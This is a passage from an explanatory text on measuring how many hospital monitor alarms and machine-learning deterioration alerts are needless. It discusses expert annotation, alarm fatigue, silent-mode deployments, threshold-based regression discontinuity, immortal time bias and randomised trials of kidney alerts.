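Most of the useless alarms in intensive care were accurate, so a better sensor wouldn't have removed them. The reviewers rarely disagreed, and only 1.2% of alarms needed a further opinion. But their judgements weren't independent, because a research assistant proposed each label before a physician checked it.

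Drew and colleagues used a published guideline to decide which correct alarms warranted treatment. They found 502 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. One patient had 334 of them, and an implanted device ended each one. The device worked whether or not a nurse came, which is unusually good evidence that the patient would have been fine without the alarm.

The guideline advises against drug treatment in hospital for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Only 12 of the other 168 episodes lasted that long, so under this rule 93% of the correct signals required no drug treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. Three of them had "do not resuscitate" orders and died. Staff tried to resuscitate the other three, and one survived to leave hospital. Measured by survival, the alarms rescued at most one of the six patients. Even that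 patient might have lived without the alarm, for instance if a nurse was already at the bedside.

Hindsight makes these judgements look easier than they were. Five seconds into an episode, nobody can be sure whether it will stop at eight seconds or become a cardiac arrest. Drew and colleagues thought waiting 30 seconds before sounding an alarm was too extreme and suggested a 10-second delay, which would have removed 85% of the 168 alarms.

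Experts can also agree and be wrong. The most common alarms in San Francisco, almost 855,000 of them, were for premature heartbeats. Coronary care units once had standing orders for nurses to start a drug when they saw certain patterns, such as five premature beats in a minute. In 1989 a randomised trial found that more patients died on such drugs than on a placebo. A panel meeting the year before would probably have called many of these alarms actionable, and a high kappa would only have shown that its members shared a mistaken belief.

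### The counterfactual in the official definition

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020) defined clinically actionable and nonactionable alarm conditions in an amendment to IEC 60601-1-8, its standard for medical alarms. An alarm condition is clinically actionable if a panel of experts "would agree" that somebody must act within the time implied by the alarm's priority, because acting is "necessary to prevent harm". It is nonactionable if the panel would agree that no action is expected within that time.

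Calling an alarm "necessary to prevent harm" means that harm would occur without the alarm but not with it. The panel can see at most one of these two potential outcomes. Whether experts "would agree" is also counterfactual, because hospitals don't convene a panel for each alarm.

The two definitions also leave a gap. Suppose a patient's oxygen level drops and any competent nurse would turn up the oxygen, but the level would have recovered anyway. The alarm is neither nonactionable, because everyone expects a response, nor actionable, because the response wasn't necessary. The standard therefore has no term for the kind of false alarm that annotation can't detect.

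In other respects the standard is more careful than a simple count of correct signals. It treats a signal about a condition the nurse already knows about as nonactionable, however ill the patient is, which separates the need for the alarm from the need for treatment. That distinction also mattered for the sepsis alerts. The standard also defines a "nuisance" alarm signal as one whose harm, in the panel's view, outweighs the benefit of the action it leads to. This definition includes the alarm's direct harm, but the panel still has to estimate the benefit.

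### Inferring need from what the staff did

Manual annotation is slow. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues reviewed the literature for *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) and found that the largest annotated set was still the 12,671 alarms from San Francisco. Their hospital, the Charité in Berlin, had logged about 13.5 million alarms in intensive care, so they wrote rules that let a computer assign the labels.

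The program labels an alarm actionable if staff respond within a set time with an intervention to counteract deterioration, and nonactionable otherwise. Its rules cover alarms about oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate. For all of these, a relevant change in medication within 15 minutes counts as a response. After a low-oxygen alarm, any increase in breathing support within 30 minutes also counts, such as a higher oxygen flow or a more invasive device. The program handled more than 1,000 alarms a minute, so it could label the half of the log that these rules cover in under five days.

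The label depends heavily on record-keeping. Almost 60% of medication times in the Charité's system were rounded down to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounds at 12:03 and a nurse gives a drug at 12:04, the record may show the drug at 12:00, before the alarm. The program will then label the alarm nonactionable unless it corrects for the rounding. It also doesn't count some real responses, including checking the patient and correcting a badly set alarm limit, which the IEC standard counts as actions.

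The program can also label an alarm actionable when an intervention follows it only by coincidence. Klopfenstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can only presume a link between an alarm and a later intervention, because the two are recorded in separate systems. Suppose a patient's medication changes once an hour on average, at random times unrelated to any alarm. About 22% of 15-minute windows will contain a change, so the program would label about 22% of the alarms actionable even if none had prompted a change.

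In the study by Klopfenstein and colleagues, three doctors separately listed the treatments that should count and then merged their lists. No panel rated the alarms one by one, so the paper has no agreement rate to compare with the 95% in San Francisco. It does describe a disagreement about what the labels were for, in which clinicians wanted very precise labels that captured the reason for acting, while data scientists wanted as many labelled alarms as possible. The team chose the scalable method and has not yet checked its labels at the bedside.

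Labelling alarms by how staff responded is circular, and better records wouldn't fix that. An alarm counts as needless if staff ignore it and as needed if they respond, even out of habit. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* described silencing an alarm without checking when it kept sounding for a patient who had been there several days. Another described a colleague who missed a sudden fall in blood pressure because somebody had silenced the alarm. A program that used only staff responses would have labelled the silenced alarms nonactionable. Under the old standing orders for premature heartbeats, it would have made the opposite error, counting each dose of a harmful drug as proof that the alarm was needed.

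Labels based on staff responses can change even if the patients and monitors stay the same. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before training and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting it and then dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. If researchers had used those responses as labels, the share of alarms labelled "needed" would have risen by eight percentage points because of a training manual.

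The Philadelphia definition partly avoids this by including alarms that staff should have acted on but didn't. But it doesn't exclude alarms that led to treatment a child didn't need. A model trained on response labels would learn to suppress the alarms that staff already ignore and keep the ones they answer by habit. Assistants that learn from whether users accept their offers face a similar problem.

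Sometimes the log doesn't even show whether anybody responded. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, 67% of the lower-priority oxygen alarms stopped without anyone silencing them. The log couldn't show whether a nurse had adjusted the oxygen or the baby had recovered without help. An observer can see which happened, but if a nurse did adjust the oxygen, the observer can't tell whether the baby would have recovered without the adjustment.

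### What one alarm does to the next

Even perfect labels for individual alarms would not capture one of the main harms of needless alarms. The IEC standard defines alarm fatigue as a situation in which frequent alarms desensitise the person who has to answer them. A needless alarm at noon may therefore make a nurse slower to answer an important one at three o'clock.

Suppose a hospital's alarms flag 100 emergencies a month and staff reach 90 of them in time. The hospital adds a new alarm that sounds 5,000 times a month and catches five emergencies the staff would otherwise have missed. Because of the extra noise, staff now reach only 80 of the original 100 in time. An annotator reviewing the new alarm's record would find five justified alarms and 4,995 that each wasted a little time. The ten extra late responses would be in the old alarms' records, where each would look like a justified alarm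 that staff answered too slowly.

The missing cost is

cost to later alarms = sum over later alarms of (fall in the chance of a timely response × harm that a timely response would prevent)

In the example this comes to 100 × 0.1 = 10 emergencies, or one for every 500 new alarms. Nobody could see an effect that small by examining alarms individually. An evaluator would have to compare periods or wards with different numbers of alarms. (Phone prompts can wear out in the same way.)

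Researchers need to agree on what alarm fatigue is before they can measure it. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined it incompletely or not at all. Some attributed it to the number of alarms, others to false or nonactionable ones. The review proposes a working definition that combines repeated exposure to alarms, sensory overload, emotional strain and weaker responses, resulting in a higher risk to patients.

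That definition combines the cause, the nurse's experience and the effect on patients, so two studies can both report "alarm fatigue" after measuring different things. Michels and colleagues counted 27 ways of measuring it, 16 of them questionnaires. Only six studies observed behaviour or took direct measurements such as response times. Findings on workload, shift and experience were inconsistent, and the review didn't assess the quality of the studies. A fatigue score can't be converted into minutes of delay for a patient, but questionnaires can reveal a real burden on staff. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites research in which 75% to 79% of intensive care nurses had stress and disturbed sleep related to alarms.

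The Philadelphia study timed how long nurses took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician there.

| Nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours | Response time in intensive care | Response time on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

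These are estimates from a statistical model, and the study was too small to adjust for the nurse's workload or how ill the child was. Nurses may also have had good reason to respond slowly, since after a loose sensor has set off 80 alarms in one afternoon, the next one probably means little.

A later video study of 100 children, led by Christopher Bonafide of the same hospital, supports that reading. Responses took more than 10 minutes on average, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary from a US government agency. But HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that nurses took only 1.2 minutes when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm. Response times also grew by 15% with each hour of a shift, possibly because of ordinary tiredness. HealthDay reports that slow responses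 endangered none of the children, but this is weak evidence that delays are safe, because only about half of 1% of the roughly 11,000 alarms were actionable. That left around 55 chances for a delay to do harm, and finding no harm in 55 cases is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 20.

In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller slowdown in three Swedish hospitals. Across 396,011 alarms, staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. In the busier departments, an alarm sounded every 30 seconds. They estimate that doubling that rate would add about one second to the high-severity time and 25 seconds to the low-severity time. These times measure only how long staff took to confirm an alarm, so they may leave out some delay in helping the patient.

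Experiments could show whether nurses ignore alarms out of fatigue or because they reasonably guess that an alarm from a noisy monitor is false, but only if they measure responses to actionable alarms. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 nurses and nursing assistants in a simulated ward. Half faced 18 alarms, eight of them actionable, and the other half faced the same eight with only three nonactionable ones. Participants dealt with 68.9% of the alarms in the noisier group and 86.7% in the quieter one. This difference doesn't establish that removing needless alarms helps people respond to the rest. Since 68.9% of 18 is about 12 alarms, participants in the noisier group could have answered all eight actionable alarms plus four others. A fair test would compare how the two groups handled the eight actionable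 alarms alone.

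## Silent running, alert thresholds and unanswered alerts

An expert panel can't tell which patients would have recovered without an alarm, but hospitals can compare patients who got a response with those who reached, or nearly reached, the alarm's threshold and got none. The system may not have been live yet, the patient's score may have stopped just short of the threshold, or staff may not have answered the alarm. How good the comparison is depends on which of these reasons applied.

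### Silent mode

In silent mode, a system records the alerts it would have sent but shows them to nobody, so the hospital sees what happens after each one when nobody acts on it.

*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) reports a 90-day silent run of a model in the paediatric intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. The model estimated each child's risk of a critical event every half hour. Critical events were resuscitation, connection to a heart-lung machine, an emergency dose of adrenaline or an unplanned breathing tube. The 1,005 patients had 99 such events. The model would have warned of 73% of them between one and 24 hours ahead, with an average of 0.21 alerts per patient-day.

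Only 4% of the alerts came within that window before an event. If a critical event is the only outcome that counts, roughly 96% of the alerts would have been needless. That figure is a little too high, because in five admissions the only early alerts came more than 24 hours ahead and so counted as false. For the other 4%, silent mode doesn't show whether a response would have prevented the event. At most, responding to 100 alerts would have led to about four rescues, and possibly none.

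"Without the alert" here means under the care the unit already gave. An older automated warning tool caught 39% of the events, and twice-daily meetings where staff named the children they were worried about caught 23%. If one of those meetings averted an emergency, the new model's alert for that child counts as needless. That is the right way to count for a hospital deciding whether to add the model to its existing care, but in a unit with no such meetings, fewer of the alerts might be needless.

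Silent mode can't measure the direct harm of an alert. Nobody walked to a bedside or frightened a parent, so the hospital knows how many interruptions to expect but not how long each would take. It also can't show how staff would respond to a warning that is right one time in 25. If alert fatigue slowed their responses to the unit's other alarms, that would appear only after launch.

### Kaiser Permanente's rollout

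An evaluator can also reconstruct a silent period afterwards by running the model on old records. Escobar, Liu and colleagues (2020) did this in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, a study of 19 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in northern California that switched on the same warning system one after another between August 2016 and January 2019.

Each hour, the system estimated every patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. It alerted when the risk reached 8%, which produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients and caught 49% of deteriorations. The alerts went to nurses working remotely, who read the chart and, if necessary, contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and called the physician.

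Escobar and colleagues used stored records from hospitals where the system wasn't yet running to calculate the scores and identify the patients who would have triggered an alert.

| After the first real or would-be alert | System not yet on (28,462 stays) | System on (15,487 stays) |
|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 20.4% | 15.8% |
| Alive at 30 days, out of hospital and not readmitted | 62.5% | 66.3% |

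The analysis adjusted for age, sex, season, insurance, diagnosis, other illnesses, severity at admission, resuscitation orders, the first alert score and the hours since admission. It also allowed for fixed differences between hospitals and for trends over time. After these adjustments, the risk of death was 16% lower with the system on (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). The estimated difference was 3.8 percentage points, or one death avoided for about every 26 stays with an alert.

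The middle column of the table shows how many alerts were needless. About 80% were needless if judged by survival, because that share of patients survived without an alert, and 62.5% were needless by the stricter outcome in the last row. The unadjusted survival rates are almost the same as those in the invented trial used earlier to explain the limits on harm. Taken at face value, they also mean that alerts could have caused the deaths of anywhere from none to almost 16% of the patients who had one.

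These results may be skewed, because chance decided the order of only the first three hospitals and practical considerations decided the rest. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review by Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), judged the study to be at moderate risk of bias because hospitals with better computing or staffing may have started earlier.

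The raw figures are also weak evidence that something besides the alerts was lowering mortality. At the first five hospitals to start, deaths fell from about 21% to 16%. At the last six, which had the system for at most three and a half months, they fell from about 20% to 11%. We would not expect a system to work best in its first weeks. But if mortality was falling everywhere, the late starters would show the biggest drop, because their "before" period goes back to 2015 and their "after" period is a single winter. The 11% is based on only 1,063 stays, so chance may explain some of the drop. Adjusting for trends should remove most of the bias from a general decline, and the adjusted difference is smaller than the raw 4.6 points.

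Hospitals with the system also had rapid-response nurses on duty around the clock with no patients of their own. Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* and point out that such an evaluation measures the model together with its workflow, not the algorithm alone. Escobar and colleagues found no clear change in treatments or monitoring that would explain the lower mortality, and couldn't rule out a broader change in hospital culture. Perhaps the same nurses doing ordinary rounds would have saved as many people, but no hospital had the nurses without the alerts, so the study can't test this.

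Attention to flagged patients might leave less for everyone else, a harm that a review of individual alerts would miss. Escobar and colleagues checked for this by also comparing the 504,889 stays in which no alert threshold was reached. The adjusted risk of death in those stays was 0.97 times as high with the system on (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.02), which makes a large harm to other patients unlikely.

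### Patients just above and just below the threshold

Although a fixed threshold rules out a log replay, it allows another method, called regression discontinuity. A patient whose score peaks at 65.1 is much like one whose score peaks at 64.9, but if the threshold is 65, only the former triggers an alert. The analyst fits one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above, then measures the jump where they meet:

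effect at the threshold = rate just above it − rate just below it

Suppose that the chance of a bad outcome without alerts rises steadily from 20% at a score of 55 to 30% at the alert threshold of 65. With alerts, it rises from 20% at 65 to 30% at 75. If patients are spread evenly across the scores, the average is 25% on both sides of the threshold, so a simple comparison suggests that alerts do nothing. But the drop from 30% to 20% at the threshold shows that alerts prevent ten bad outcomes per 100 patients there. The trend below the threshold also shows that 30% of patients at 65 would have a bad outcome without an alert, so 70% of alerts at that score are needless.

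Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used this design at Stanford Hospital in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*. The score was the Epic Deterioration Index, which runs from 0 to 100 and updates every 15 minutes. When the score reached 65, the system alerted the patient's nurse and physician and prompted them to meet, go through a checklist and consider preventive steps, but it required no particular treatment. The study covered 9,938 patients admitted to four units, and its main estimate comes from the 963 whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold.

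| Outcome | Change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid-response call, transfer to intensive care or cardiac arrest | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Any of these, or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid-response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

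The design works only if patients just above and just below a score of 65 are alike apart from the alert. Gallo and colleagues found no jump at 65 in age, other illnesses or the timing of the highest score, and no bunching that would suggest someone had altered scores to cross the threshold. They also repeated the analysis on 1,731 patients whose scores the hospital had calculated silently. Bad outcomes were 2.7 points higher just above 65 (95% confidence interval −3.7 to 9.1), so the score alone doesn't seem to produce a drop. This is a good use of silent data, but the interval is too wide to rule out a modest jump.

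The result also depends on how far from 65 the analyst looks, and the confidence interval includes zero once the range exceeds nine points on either side. Using each patient's highest score may also bias the result, because a response to the alert might stop the score from rising further. Gallo and colleagues saw little sign of this and expected any such bias to make the alerts look less effective.

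The estimate applies only near a score of 65, because only there were similar patients treated differently. At 85 every patient had an alert, and at 45 none did. Gallo and colleagues suggest that alerts may be redundant at high scores, where the team can already see that the patient is in trouble, and may have little to prevent at low ones. Either could be true, but neither can be confirmed from the Stanford data. Of the 771 patients who reached 65, 421 scored above the seven-point range, so the estimate is of little use for judging the effect of alerts on most patients who triggered one.

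The outcome is also a problem, because staff decide whether to make a rapid-response call and the alert changes who is in the room when they decide. If a patient's blood pressure drops without an alert, the nurse calls the rapid-response team, which gives fluids. With an alert, the physician is already at the bedside and gives the same fluids, so there is one fewer escalation on record but the patient is no better off. The workflow could also increase escalations, if a worried team calls for help it would otherwise have done without. Transfers to intensive care involve a similar decision. Deaths depend on such decisions much less, if at all, but the interval for deaths runs from a large benefit to a large harm.

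Reducing the number of calls may still be worthwhile, since each one takes a team away from other patients. The reduction would then count as team time saved, not as rescues.

### Answered and unanswered alerts

Once a system is live, staff answer some alerts and not others, and the unanswered ones can serve as a comparison group, though an imperfect one. The best-known case is TREWS, a machine-learning alert for sepsis that asks a clinician to confirm it. Taj and colleagues report that Adams and colleagues (2022) followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%.

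Taj and colleagues rated that comparison at serious risk of bias, the worst rating among the three non-randomised studies they reviewed. Clinicians probably respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill or more clearly infected, and on shifts with more staff. Some of these tendencies inflate the apparent benefit of answering an alert, and others reduce it.

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, using a year of alerts on the general wards of a Korean university hospital. The system, DeepCARS, predicts cardiac arrest from four vital signs. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of the 2,906 admissions with alerts. Cardiac arrest followed in 15 of the admissions where staff responded (1.06%) and in 31 of the others (2.07%). The adjusted risk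 ratio was 0.54.

A gap like this can appear even if answering an alert does nothing. Suppose patients are at greater risk at night, when fewer staff are around to answer, and that the response makes no difference to anyone:

| | Alerts answered | Arrests among them | Alerts unanswered | Arrests among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 800 | 8 (1%) | 200 | 2 (1%) |
| Night | 200 | 6 (3%) | 800 | 24 (3%) |
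| All | 1,000 | 14 (1.4%) | 1,000 | 26 (2.6%) |

The Korean hospital's rapid-response team worked from 07:00 to 18:00 on non-holiday weekdays, and Park and colleagues say that many patients in the unanswered group came in outside those hours. They adjusted for the weekday of admission but not for the hour of the alert, and they couldn't obtain data on patients' other illnesses. The direction of the resulting bias is unclear because patients whose alerts staff answered looked healthier on admission but slightly sicker at the time of the alert.

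The wait for a response also creates a gap between the answered and unanswered groups. An alert counts as answered only if the patient avoids cardiac arrest until somebody responds. A patient who arrests two hours after the alert, before anyone has come, presumably falls into the unanswered group, however soon staff would have arrived. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients in the answered group can't, by definition, arrest during the wait.

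It wouldn't take many such cases to produce the Korean result. Suppose that 16 of the 46 arrests happened before staff could respond, and that responding made no difference to the other 30:

| | Answered | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions | 1,409 | 1,497 |
| Arrests before staff could respond | 0 | 16 |
| Later arrests | 15 | 15 |
| Arrest rate | 1.06% | 2.07% |
| Arrest rate, later arrests only | 1.06% | 1.01% |

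These are exactly the published totals, produced without any effect. The 16 was invented to fit them, and the true figure may be much smaller. The usual remedy is to start follow-up at the same point for everyone, say six hours after the alert, group patients by whether anyone had responded by then, and count only later arrests. For their survival curves, Park and colleagues instead started follow-up at the response for answered alerts and at the alert for unanswered ones, so they excluded the time between alert and response for the answered group only.

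They also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result away. The factor would need to be linked to both answering and arrest by a risk ratio of about 3.1, though a ratio of 1.5 would be enough to extend the confidence interval to no effect. The E-value covers only hidden differences between patients, so it doesn't address bias created by how the groups were defined.

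Immortal time probably matters less for TREWS, where the window was three hours instead of 24 and few patients die that quickly. It also can't explain another Korean finding, that bad outcomes were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four. Patients in the late group had already survived at least 20 hours, which should make them look safer. Many of the late responses probably had little to do with the alert and were reactions to patients who were visibly getting worse.

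DeepCARS may still work. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compared 70,933 admissions before its launch with 93,828 afterwards in three smaller hospitals. Ward arrests were 21% lower after the launch, once adjusted. This figure covers all admissions, while the 46% reduction in the earlier study covers only those with an answered alert. The two results are compatible, because if responding to alerts caused the whole gap between answered and unanswered alerts, responses at the university hospital would have reduced ward arrests by 17%, from about 84 to the 70 it had.

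The before-and-after comparison avoids bias from whose alerts get answered, but not from other changes over time. The main analysis didn't adjust for calendar year. When Kim and colleagues matched patients on hospital and year, the risk ratio for arrest was 0.73, with a confidence interval from 0.40 to 1.32. Both studies had authors from VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS.

### Which comparison reveals needless alerts

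Silent mode is the best of the three methods for counting needless alerts because it shows what happens without action at every score, in patients nobody selected. The Kaiser comparison works similarly, but patients in earlier years or at other hospitals might have fared differently for other reasons. The 96% from Philadelphia concerns emergencies within a day and the 80% from Kaiser concerns deaths within a month, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

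The threshold design ranks second. It gives a credible estimate of what happens without action, but only for patients near the threshold, where needless alerts are likely to be more common than among patients with higher scores. A hospital that applied the figure at 65 to all its alerts would probably overstate how many were needless. The threshold design ranks above silent mode for the separate question of whether responding helps, which silent mode alone can't answer. It can address that question without comparing different hospitals or years.

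Nearly 98% of the Korean patients whose alerts went unanswered had no cardiac arrest on the ward, but staff may have ignored those alerts because the patients looked well, so the figure can't be assumed to hold for the alerts staff did answer. The TREWS comparison is even less useful for measuring needless alerts, because it includes only patients who had sepsis, so it leaves out everyone the system flagged by mistake.

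A hospital whose alerts have been live for years no longer has patients who score above the threshold without triggering an alert. Gallo and colleagues suggest moving the threshold in steps and repeating the analysis each time. For example, raising it from 65 to 70 would show how patients with scores in that range fare without an alert. To learn the same about patients who score 85, the hospital would have to raise the threshold above 85 or withhold some alerts at random.

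## Trials that withhold alerts at random

A hospital can measure what its alerts do most directly by running the kind of trial imagined earlier, in which a coin flip decides whether staff see each alert. The system still records the withheld alerts, and those patients get the usual care. Apart from chance, the two groups then differ only in whether staff see the alert, and this is true at every risk score, not just near a threshold.

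Write S = 1 for a case in which the system would act, and Z = 1 if the coin allows the action. Then

effect of acting = P(good outcome | S = 1, Z = 1) − P(good outcome | S = 1, Z = 0)

This is the average effect among the cases the system would act on. As before, the last term is also the share of alerts that are needless. The design can't reveal missed actions, because the trial includes only patients the system flags.

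A trial that randomises individual patients measures what one alert does in a hospital where many others are sounding. A nurse worn out by alerts about other patients is just as worn out when caring for someone whose alert the computer withheld, so that harm falls on both groups and cancels out of the comparison. Randomising whole hospitals or wards instead measures how introducing the system affects everybody.

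| Effect | Coin for each patient | Coin for each hospital or ward |
|---|---|---|
| Help or harm to the flagged patient | Measured directly | Diluted among patients with no alert |
| Clinicians learn from alerts and treat others better | Hidden, because both groups gain | Included |
| Alert fatigue slows care for others | Hidden, because both groups lose | Included |

### Two trials of kidney alerts

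Doctors often overlook acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms, so many hospitals have added alerts for it. Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested one such alert at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When somebody opened the chart of a patient whose blood tests met the criteria, the record system randomly assigned the patient to visible or silent alerts. The visible alert appeared whenever a clinician who could write orders opened the chart, but after a clinician responded, it did not reappear for that clinician for 48 hours. It linked to some low-risk tests but recommended no treatment.

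In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues (2023) tested a more specific alert in patients who had kidney injury and were taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs or acid reducers, all of which may affect the kidneys. The alert listed the drugs and prompted clinicians to consider whether the patient needed them.

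| | 2021 trial | 2023 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 6,030 | 5,060 |
| Hospitals | Four teaching, two non-teaching | Four teaching |
| Change in care within 24 hours (alert v no alert) | Intravenous fluids ordered: 38.4% v 34.8% | A named drug stopped: 61.1% v 55.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days | 21.3% v 20.9% | 23.1% v 25.3% |
| Relative risk (95% confidence interval) | 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) | 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01) |
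| Deaths within 14 days | 8.9% v 8.9% | 10.0% v 11.2% |

Both alerts changed clinicians' behavior slightly, but neither clearly changed patient outcomes. The 2023 result is still compatible with a useful benefit. Among the 3,298 patients on acid reducers, 27% of those with alerts had a bad outcome, versus 31% of those without. But Wilson and colleagues estimate that stopping the acid reducer accounted for only about a tenth of this difference, so either the alert helped in some other way or much of the difference was due to chance.

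Judged by the 14-day outcome, about 79% of the alerts in the 2021 trial were needless, because that share of the control group did well without one. The system generated 226,316 alerts, including the silent ones, or about 38 per patient, and they reached a median of seven clinicians per patient. By the limits derived earlier, the alerts could have turned a good outcome into a bad one for 0% to 21% of the patients who had them.

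*Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten non-randomised studies of kidney alerts, seven of which reported better patient outcomes, while the randomised trials found less benefit and some signs of harm. One likely reason for the difference is that hospitals introduce alerts while improving kidney care in other ways. A meta-analysis, *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, concluded that the alerts are unlikely to cut deaths by as much as 10%. It also linked them to more dialysis, which could mean either harm or timely treatment.

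### More deaths at two hospitals

The average in the 2021 trial concealed a large difference between hospitals.

| Deaths within 14 days | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |
| All six | 272 of 3,059 (8.9%) | 265 of 2,971 (8.9%) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, the relative risk of death was 1.82 (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72, P = 0.003). Wilson and colleagues consider chance an unlikely explanation. They had planned to compare hospitals before alerts started at either non-teaching hospital. The control group's death rate of 8.6% also matched the rate at those two hospitals two years earlier, so it wasn't unusually low.

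However, the researchers chose to split the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, and there are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups. The planned test of whether the effect on deaths differed among the six hospitals gave much weaker evidence (P = 0.05). Adjusting for how ill patients were at the start also lowered the relative risk to 1.58 (1.08 to 2.31), so some of the gap came from chance differences between the patients in the two trial arms.

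The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. An alert can kill a patient only by changing somebody's behaviour, so if it killed seven in every hundred, it must have changed something crucial for at least those seven. Yet across the trial, alerts raised orders for intravenous fluids by about four percentage points and urine tests by about two. These are net figures, so larger increases and decreases may have partly cancelled out, and the orders would not show whether an alert had distracted a doctor. Even so, a smaller harm, or none, seems more likely than the full seven points.

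*Researchers and IRBs Reconsider Minimal Risk After Trial Results* (Coons, 2021) reports that Wilson had expected to find that doctors gave too much fluid. But the difference in deaths didn't shrink after accounting for fluids, drugs, kidney consultations, the type of clinician who saw the alert, or the number of other alerts. Wilson and colleagues suggest that alerts may distract clinicians from more important care, or push them to do something for fear of a lawsuit. Large teaching hospitals may also have safeguards that the smaller ones lack, for example against wrong drug doses.

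The researchers then reviewed every death in the trial at the two hospitals. Patients had died of heart failure, cancer and sepsis, and the causes of death showed no pattern that separated the groups. The lack of a pattern is only weak evidence against a real effect, because a chart can show the cause of death but not whether the patient would have lived without the alert. Wilson told Coons that nobody would have expected a single mechanism if the alerts had saved lives, and that the same is probably true of harm.

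If the whole difference is real, the alerts caused the deaths of at least 7.0% of the patients who had them at those hospitals, or about 27 people. A simple confidence interval for that lower limit is 2.4% to 11.6%. The upper limit is 15.6%, the death rate in the alert group. It would apply if the alerts caused every death in that group and also saved everyone who would have died without them.

Knowing the type of hospital also raises the lower limit for the trial as a whole. The limit is zero from the totals alone, because death rates in the two groups were equal, but 27 out of 3,059, or 0.9%, with the split. The frailty record raised the limit in the same way in the earlier example. But an analyst who looks for a split after seeing the data will usually find a subgroup that did worse by luck, and the calculation counts the harm in that subgroup without subtracting the benefit in others.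 A fair test would apply the same split to new patients. Detecting a harm half as large, 12.1% against 8.6%, would take about 1,200 patients in each group, and the two hospitals had supplied a total of only 765.

Wilson and colleagues planned to return to the two hospitals in the 2023 trial. The first safety check, at the teaching hospitals, found no sign of harm, but the ethics board refused to let them extend the trial.

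### When control patients benefit from other people's alerts

A clinician who sees alerts about some patients may start looking for kidney injury in all of them, including those whose alerts the trial withholds. This effect, called contamination, improves the control group's care and makes the alert seem less effective than it is. Wilson and colleagues made their first trial 20% larger to allow for contamination. This made a smaller effect easier to detect but, as they say, didn't remove the bias.

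In the 2023 trial, Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the alert's effect faded the longer a hospital used it (P = 0.51) or depended on how many alerts the clinician had already seen (P = 0.48). They had planned to compare the control group with patients from earlier years, but the pandemic ruined that comparison. Bad outcomes had occurred in 16.8% of similar patients before the trial, compared with about a quarter of the control group, presumably because the later patients were sicker.

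These checks would probably reveal slow, steady learning if it were substantial. They are less useful if clinicians changed their habits after the first one or two alerts, because nearly all the data would come from after the change. Teaching sessions before the 2021 trial could also have changed clinicians' habits in both groups from the first day.

### Sepsis alerts and heart tracings

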